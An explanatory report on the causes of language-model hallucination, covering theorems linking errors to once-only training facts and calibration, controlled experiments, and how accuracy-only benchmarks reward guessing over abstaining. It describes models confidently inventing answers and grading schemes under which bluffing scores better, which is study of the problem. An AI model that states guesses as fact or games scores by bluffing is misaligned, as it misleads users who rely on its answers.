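# Why language models give confident wrong answers: training that favours answering, missing domain boundaries and incidental training data

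## What is a hallucination, and at which stages of training could it arise?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. The assistants answer many factual questions correctly, but sometimes they give a false answer just as confidently. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) opens with an example. (Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.) On 11 November 2025, the researchers asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and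 added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

One right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT's answer included the caveat that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but it still presented an invented meaning as one of the most common. None of the three abstained (declined to answer for lack of knowledge) or asked where the user had come across the letters.

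In this report, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. Gibberish does not count because nobody would believe it, and a lucky guess does not count because it is true, even if the model produced it in the same way as its errors. "Confidence" refers to the wording and implies nothing about an inner state. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, treat a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, because a flat assertion gives the reader no cue to check it.

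The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without any external stimulus. It remains in use for language models, although some researchers dislike the borrowing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the philosophical objection that a language model does not misperceive anything but is indifferent to truth.

### Errors about the world and errors about a supplied text

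An answer can be wrong about the world or about a document that the user has pasted in. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) bases its tests on a similar distinction. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the supplied text. For example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model replies "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the model's training data, and the supplied text can neither support nor refute it. In the paper's example, the model describes the collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

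Extrinsic hallucination is close to "error about the world" but not identical to it. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and, in late 2024, it names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The answer is false but agrees with its training data, so Bang and colleagues classify it as a matter of "factuality" rather than hallucination. Under the broader definition above, it is a hallucination. The broader definition is also easier to apply, since outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data; Bang and colleagues had to assume that the models had trained on Wikipedia. The three causes below concern errors about the world, including outdated answers, but not misreadings of a supplied document.

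Other papers define hallucination differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, even a true statement could be a hallucination if the source document did not support it. The word later came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. They use a question about Sherlock Holmes to show how these senses conflict. A passage gives his address as 221B Baker Street, the user asks where he lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark this as a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might accept it. Liu and colleagues want researchers to state, for every test, which source of truth it uses and which source takes priority when two conflict.

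Because researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination, published figures can measure different things. Kim and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, and all but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work.

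*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses a far wider definition, taken from an earlier mathematical paper. It counts as a hallucination any mismatch between a model's output and the single correct output for a given input. Under that definition, one can prove that every computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs, and Cossio concludes that the problem is inevitable. The proof has little bearing on the PGGB case, because the definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. A program that gave that reply to every question would be useless, but it would never state a falsehood.

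### How developers make a model

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, divide model development into six stages, from data collection to use, and find possible causes of hallucination in all of them. Most of the argument about confident falsehoods concerns four steps.

Pretraining comes first. Developers gather a corpus, a very large body of text, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make that token more probable. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

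p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining raises the probability that the model assigns, on average, to the passages in the corpus. To write, the model picks a next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

This procedure does not check whether statements are true. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a pretrained model tends to continue with a date, because dates follow such words in the corpus. It may do this even if his birthday is not in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such errors remain even when every sentence in the corpus is true.

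Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts and good answers written by people or other models, and continue the next-token training on them. The model learns from these examples how an assistant responds. If the examples rarely include "I don't know", the model also learns to say it rarely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader can be a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. For mathematics or programming, it can instead be software that checks an answer against a known solution or runs the code. In both cases, how the grader scores an abstention strongly affects whether training favours guessing.

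In the last step, selection, developers try many versions of a model and choose among them largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. This does not change any model's parameters, but it determines which data, methods and versions developers keep. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An abstention counts the same as an error, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise the score but cannot lower it. Some rankings now include other measures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gives 10% of the weight in its main index to accuracy on one factual benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on the same benchmark.

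### Abstention and calibration

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Refusing a dangerous request is not abstention, and neither is a hedged guess such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1931", although Kim and colleagues group hedged guesses with abstentions as expressed uncertainty.

Abstaining can also be a mistake. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, assuming the models had seen the answers in training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, declined to answer 83% of the questions and got 9% right, so it would have told a user few falsehoods but also very little of use. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, declined 4% and got 53% right.

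A model needs some estimate of how likely its answer is to be right in order to abstain at the right moments. Calibration is how closely such estimates match the facts. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. Likewise, a language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right, and the same holds for other probabilities.

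Good calibration does not prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme hypothetical models. The first gets every question wrong and, when a tester asks afterwards, reports 0% confidence in each answer, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it hallucinates every time. The second also reports 0% confidence but gets every question right, so it never hallucinates despite having the worst possible calibration. In a more ordinary case, a model might correctly assign a 3% probability to its best guess at an obscure birthday, then state the date without showing the reader that estimate.

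### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its accuracy is 50%. Its hallucination rate depends on what one divides the 20 wrong answers by:

- as a share of all questions, 20 out of 100, or 20%
- as a share of attempted questions, 20 out of 70, or 29%
- as a share of questions not answered correctly, 20 out of 50, or 40%

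All three denominators are in use. Kalai and colleagues divide by all questions, and *HalluScore* (2026) divides by all responses. Bang and colleagues divide by attempts, as does *KGHaluBench* (2026) for one of its two rates. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, divides by the questions not answered correctly, as does *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the factual benchmark used in the Artificial Analysis index.

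*AA-Omniscience* began with 6,000 hard questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. A grading model classifies each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per ton, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply saying that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. The instructions tell every model to answer only if it is confident and state that abstaining is better than being wrong.

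The table gives all three rates for three real models. The figures for the two older models come from the 2025 paper. Those for Claude Fable 5.2, a current model, come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions, so its row is not directly comparable with the other two. Where the publishers give only one rate, or only the accuracy and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones), the other rates are calculated from those figures. The attempts column excludes partly correct answers.

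| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of attempts | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |

GPT-5 looks three times as bad as Claude 4.5 Haiku in the last column, but the two are about level by share of attempts. Haiku got far fewer questions right, though it declined most of those it could not answer, which GPT-5 seldom did despite the instructions. The share of attempts is the useful figure for someone deciding whether to believe an answer. The last column is useful for detecting a habit of guessing, because it isolates what a model does when it lacks the right answer.

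The hallucination rate in the last column can mislead if read alone. Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong on about one question in eight, yet its rate is 57%, because the rate is a share of only the questions a model does not answer correctly, and Fable 5.2 has few of those. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, 8%, but a model can reach such a figure by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it knows little. The rate can also rise while a model improves in other respects. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

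### Where the three proposed causes would act

Training and scoring that reward answers would give a model an answer bias, a learned tendency to answer when it should abstain. This bias would arise in supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and selection by benchmark scores, and would add to the errors left by pretraining. Without a domain boundary, an explicit definition of the subjects or tasks on which a model should answer, an assistant would treat every question as within its scope. The missing boundary would have its effect mainly in post-training, where developers could have taught the model what to decline. Incidental data, text in the corpus that is irrelevant to the purpose for which developers gathered it, would act in pretraining. Either it would weaken what the model learns about the subjects that matter, or the model would later repeat it in a wrong answer.

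## Why would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

A model can repeat the errors found in any corpus gathered from the web, but removing those errors would not stop it from stating falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model pretrained on entirely true text should still state some falsehoods, and derived a minimum rate. The same four researchers published a revised proof in *Nature* in 2026.

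"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of its co-author Adam Kalai and told to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. A model can produce such answers without having been trained on a false sentence about Kalai, because it has learned to put some date where a birthday belongs.

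Turning this intuition into a theorem takes care, because some models never err. A program that always replies "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free corpus. But both are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimises for. A perfect predictor would make no errors either, but it would need an impossibly large corpus. The proof therefore has to cover models that predict well after training on a large but finite corpus.

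### From writing text to judging it

Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1". The valid texts form the set V, and those with at least one falsehood form the set E. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. The corpus is a sample from a probability distribution p over X, and because the corpus is error-free, p gives every text in E a probability of zero. Pretraining produces a model p̂, another probability distribution over X. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that a text it writes contains a falsehood.

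Kalai and colleagues compare this writing task with the simpler one of deciding whether a given text is valid. Half of the test texts are draws from p, and so are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can do this simpler task if we call a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability that each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of test texts that the rule gets wrong.

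Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Then δ is the gap between the model's total probability for T and its true probability, |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

For example, suppose the corpus contains no statements about one person's birthday. Of the 365 possible statements, one is true and 364 are false. If the model gives each a probability of 1/365, they all fall just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every statement as an error. It is wrong only about the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

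The proof splits the texts at the threshold, 1/|E|. If the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, the rule wrongly calls it valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so this mistake adds that amount to err_iiv. The same error adds more than 1/|E| to err, which is at least twice as much.

Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are the valid texts it classifies as errors. Let B be the set of all texts at or below the threshold. The valid texts in B make up p(B)/2 of the test, so twice their contribution to err_iiv is p(B). The total probability the model assigns to B is within δ of p(B). Valid texts account for very little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. Errors in B therefore have a total probability of at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding this bound to the one for texts above the threshold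 gives the theorem.

The result helps explain why models state falsehoods, because the causes of misclassification, which researchers have studied for decades, also lead to false statements. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones. Its err_iiv is therefore low and the bound is close to zero, which fits the fact that pretrained models seldom misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can do better than chance on the birthday of a person missing from the corpus.

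The bound is useful only if errors greatly outnumber valid texts. For a true-or-false question, |E| is 1, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem allows a model that always abstains to make no errors, because such a model has a large δ. In the single-birthday example, "I don't know" can be added to the valid texts even though the source text always states the date. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" then makes no errors. T contains only that reply, which has a probability of 1 under the model and 0 in the source text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

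Pretraining pushes a model away from such a state. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts drawn from p, which is high when the model gives a low probability to texts that do occur. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all texts in T by a number s, then rescale all its probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that, at s = 1, the loss changes with s at a rate of p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If the model gives T a total probability of 70% when the true figure is 60%, slightly lowering the probabilities of texts in T reduces the loss. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, its training has not finished while δ is clearly above zero.

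Adding many abstentions to the corpus would not fix the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of its training text did, but those writers did not abstain on the questions that this particular model cannot answer. The writer of an obituary usually knows the date of birth and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries will state one too, even when it does not know the date.

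A small δ is a weak requirement, so the theorem applies to more models than it would under a stricter one. Even a model that knew nothing about the language and gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0. The measure is also taken at only one threshold, whereas full calibration would require a match at all of them.

The argument applies to pretrained models and only partly to finished assistants. Two calibration charts in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, reprinted in both *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) and the 2025 preprint, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate well before reinforcement learning and noticeably less well afterwards. Once δ is large, the theorem no longer guarantees any errors, but they can still occur. For example, a model that always gave the same wrong date for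 our one person would have a δ of 1 and an error rate of 100%. A model without hallucinations must therefore be miscalibrated in this sense, but miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucinations.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 does not determine how large err_iiv is. For one class of facts, a simple count of the training data gives an estimate. Kalai and Vempala found this count in the earlier paper, which is about a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains.

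"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Its example of an arbitrary fact is what a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where and why she ate it. If the training text doesn't mention her lunch, a model can't work out what she ate from the rest of the text. A model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 from the rules of arithmetic, even if that comparison never appears in its training text. The paper's theorem covers only arbitrary facts. It states that the share of a model's generated statements that are hallucinations is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections that are small for large corpora. If half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it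 describes.

Facts that appear only once in a corpus can be used to estimate how much is missing from it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. When facts are drawn at random from a large source, the chance that the next draw will be new is called the missing mass. It can be estimated by the share of draws so far that have occurred exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices concern people who appear only once, then about 20% of further notices will concern people who have not appeared at all. A model may well have learned the once-only facts themselves, since they are in the corpus.

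Kalai and colleagues extended this result to prompts and abstention. In their setting each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list and independently of all other questions. The training data consist of N questions with replies, each reply being either the right answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. With at least 99% probability, whatever the training method:

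err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, uses the fact that the right answers to unseen questions have no influence on training, so they can be treated as if they were picked at random after training ended. Judged against answers picked this way, the "is it valid?" rule is wrong half the time on average. So err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass. Theorem 1 doubles err_iiv, which recovers the missing mass, the quantity that the singleton rate estimates.

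The *Nature* paper summarises the result as a rule of thumb that pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear exactly once. The full formula supports this only for very large N. The table uses sr = 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, which makes the second term 0.005.

| Training examples (N) | Sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate |
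|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The formula gives no guarantee below about 330,000 examples. This matters if one applies it to birthdays alone, because N then counts only the birthday examples in the corpus. The low figures arise because the proof has to allow for unlucky samples. They do not mean that a model trained on a million examples would do better than one trained on ten billion.

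Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error rate of a calibrated learner that memorises every answer in the training data. On unseen questions, this learner abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With the same figures and ten billion examples, its error rate is at most about 20%. This is close to the lower bound, so in this setting the singleton rate nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

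The setting is artificial, though. Real facts are seldom fully independent. A surname, for example, is a clue to a birthplace, and a job title is a clue to a degree. The theorem also assumes that people ask questions as often as those questions appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and expect even higher error rates when the assumption doesn't hold.

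### An experiment with controlled repetition

It is hard to change how often facts appear in a commercial model's corpus, so Miao and Kearns built small corpora in which they could control this for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, February 2026). They randomly drew the number of times each fact appeared from a family of distributions in which a few facts may recur very often. By changing one parameter, they could move from a corpus full of repeats to one in which almost every fact appeared once.

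Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which are among the simplest language models, on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model picks each item based only on the one before it, so it can combine parts of two true records into a false one, for example by giving a drama the year of another drama. After training, each model generated 10,000 new records, and Miao and Kearns counted those that did not match a real film. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data went from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

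Errors rise with the singleton rate, as the theorem predicts, but only half as steeply as "20% singletons, 20% errors" would suggest. In principle, miscalibration accounts for the gap, because the theorem subtracts it from the singleton rate, and in these models it grew as once-only facts became more common. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to which quantities to vary. They did not strictly check it, because the exact relation varied widely between kinds of model and data. A model that uses only the previous item as context is also bad at this task for reasons unrelated to rare facts. Models with longer context made fewer errors, but Miao and Kearns report that the same relationship held.

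They then deliberately raised miscalibration by counting a small part of the training data an extra time, while keeping the share of facts that appeared only once unchanged. In some cases, adding 312 examples this way, about 6% of the corpus, halved the share of false records.

In the second part, they tested transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They wrote 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, and fine-tuned four models from 2019 and 2020: two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2. The once-only share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower shares again went with fewer false biographies and faster learning. They also trained the smaller T5 model on data with a once-only share of about 28%, normally for the first two-thirds of the run and then with 5% of the examples repeated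 ten times each. Its hallucination rate, as a share of generated statements, fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about level. A model trained without the repetition kept improving at that task, but its hallucination rate stayed higher.

The same treatment made both GPT-2 models worse. They improved, by 8–10%, only when the repetition came at the start of training. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chat models than T5 is, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how the method would affect those models.

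Repetition also lowers the hallucination rate by making a model more likely to write about the facts that appear most often in its training data. This reduces falsehoods when nobody chooses the subject, but it might not help much when a user asks about an obscure person, which the experiment's hallucination rate does not cover.

The experiment supports a link between facts that appear only once in the training data and falsehoods in small models trained on artificial data. It does not measure how much of a current assistant's hallucination comes from such facts. The journal lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", evidently the two people who proved the 2023 theorem. They knew the mathematics well, but they also had an interest in the result.

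### Errors that rare facts do not explain

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Lawyers have paid a $5,000 fine for submitting court cases that a chatbot made up. Yet references should have a low singleton rate, because authors want people to notice their work. A title tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other papers. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged in the earlier paper that their theorem gives no statistical reason for models to invent references, and Kalai and colleagues repeat the point in *Nature*.

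This limits what the singleton rate can explain, though it does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors above that minimum may arise because a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database built from the same corpus would. Kalai and Vempala had similarly suggested limited capacity, since a model's parameters must hold a great deal besides titles, but neither paper tests its explanation.

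A model that represents a task badly is the second main source of error in the 2025 and 2026 papers. The simplest example is counting letters. When asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", although there is only one. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume in their preprint, the difference in their answers comes from the models themselves.

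For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues can put a number on this kind of failure:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

In the formula, C is the smallest number of choices that any question offers. G is the family of all "is it valid?" rules that can be built from models of a given type, and opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any of these rules achieves. The formula can be applied to trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart, and opt(G) is 1/2. With two choices, the minimum error rate is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. More training data would not lower it,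 but a model that used more of the preceding words would get both right.

Some answers are too hard to compute. Suppose the corpus contains encrypted messages with their correct decryptions, and a user asks for the decryption of a new message. If the encryption is secure, no practical program can tell the right decryption from a random one. "I don't know" would be a valid reply, but the corpus contains decryptions, so a calibrated model will produce them too, and nearly all of its decryptions will be wrong. These errors resemble those in the birthday example, except that the information needed for an answer is present and the model cannot extract it in any reasonable time.

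The preprint also discusses prompts unlike anything in the training data, such as "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" This question is probably rare in ordinary text, and some models may get it wrong. The preprint gives no theorem or experiment for this case. Models can also copy errors from false text, but the proofs don't cover this cause because they assume a clean corpus.

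### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, as a claim that nothing can be done, since post-training can reduce hallucination but leaves the model less well calibrated. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, do claim that nobody can eliminate it, whatever the model's design or training method.

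The proof uses the wide definition of hallucination described earlier: any departure from f, a function that gives the one correct output for each input. Its method is diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof numbers all models, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. It then constructs f so that f's answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, f's answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. A stronger version makes f's answer to question 10 differ from those of models 1 to 10, and likewise for every other number. Each model is then wrong on every question from its own number onward, which is infinitely many.

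The proof is sound, but it constructs f specifically to make the models fail. It does not show that the questions people ask have answers of that sort. Xu and colleagues do list some natural problems that are beyond what a model can compute, such as writing out every string of a given length using two characters. The number of strings doubles with each added character, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that must eventually fail.

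They concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. This fits awkwardly with their formal definition, which also counts an abstention as a mismatch. They also concede that the main theorem does not apply to a model that draws on a database or other outside source, because that gives the model information about f beyond its training examples.

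The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system could use a calculator and a database of answers to fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but by their own theorem it could not be calibrated. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the models that come straight out of pretraining.

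Both results can be true, because a program that can't answer every question correctly can still avoid errors by answering few enough questions. In practice, it matters how much a system can answer without error, and the counterexample, which consists of a calculator and a list, answers too little for most people to pay for it as an assistant.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) gives a limit on this trade-off for yes-or-no questions. In a formal theory of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. Suppose a program is asked whether each statement is a theorem. By a classical result in logic, no program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain or give any answer on the rest. If such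 a program never errs, it must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation.

Imamura does not present this as new mathematics, and notes that it is a worst-case result with no bearing on how often real models err. The result also does not apply to simpler theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. A program can in principle settle every statement in that theory. Xu and colleagues still list it among the problems that cause hallucination, because the time needed to settle a statement grows faster than exponentially. The two claims are compatible because a model that runs out of time could abstain.

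*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) gives a different reply. It accepts that a model will fail on infinitely many inputs, but proves that the probability of meeting one can be made as small as desired, given a suitable algorithm and enough good data. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone will ever ask one. The proof shows that such an algorithm and data set exist, whether or not anyone could assemble them. So if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limits of computation.

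More data should also shrink the missing mass, and with it the minimum error rate in the singleton theorem, but it is unclear how fast. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They work in the 2023 setting, without prompts, and define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate when the missing mass is large. But they prove that, with high probability, any model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. This is because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the setting assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so a statement from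 outside the training data is likely to be false. Adding data does not remove the errors as long as the model continues to innovate.

This means no form of miscalibration would let a model state new arbitrary facts safely. The model can still abstain, since "I don't know" can itself be a statement in the training data. The assumption about unseen statements also excludes anything a model can work out. A model that has learned to add can give the sum of two numbers it has never seen together, which Das and Srivastava call innovation, and be right every time.

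## Do tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing?

A pretrained model makes errors that a finished assistant could avoid by saying "I don't know", and researchers have many methods for making models do this more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists partly because developers judge those methods by benchmarks that count "I don't know" as a failure. The mathematical part of their argument is easy to prove, but the evidence is weaker for the part about how companies develop models.

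### Why a guess beats an abstention

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would average 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones, scoring 10 points more than a model that always abstains.

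Kalai and colleagues prove that when "I don't know" earns no credit, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the question and whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. They assume that the list of plausible answers is finite and that at least one of them earns credit. The probabilities that the individual answers are right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining.

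The proof does not apply to questions where "I don't know" is the right answer. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both ran from the scene of a bombing. The model has to answer who probably planted the bomb, and it gets credit for saying that this can't be known.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Some exams for people deduct marks for errors so that blind guessing does not pay. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds

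t = L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if confidence exceeds (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

An examiner can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the chance of being right, exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the first scheme with a penalty of L = t/(1 − t), so the two schemes rank models identically.

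Error penalties are an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition program should decline to classify something. They propose stating in the question how the examiner will score errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the model isn't told whether an error loses no points or nine, so its score depends partly on whether its tendency to guess or abstain happens to suit the penalty the examiner chose. With an open rubric, a good model should guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often as the penalty rises.

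They want the developers of existing benchmarks to add such rubrics. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but they rarely appear on the leaderboards that companies and customers watch.

### How ten popular benchmarks treat abstention

To find out what the popular tests reward, Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are benchmarks with leaderboards of their own. Together they contain ten different benchmarks, and nine give no credit for abstaining:

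- MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which are sets of competition problems
- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which test reasoning
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions
- SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions

The tenth is WildBench, in which a second model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, so WildBench may also favour guessing. Model graders also sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics, which can reward bluffing.

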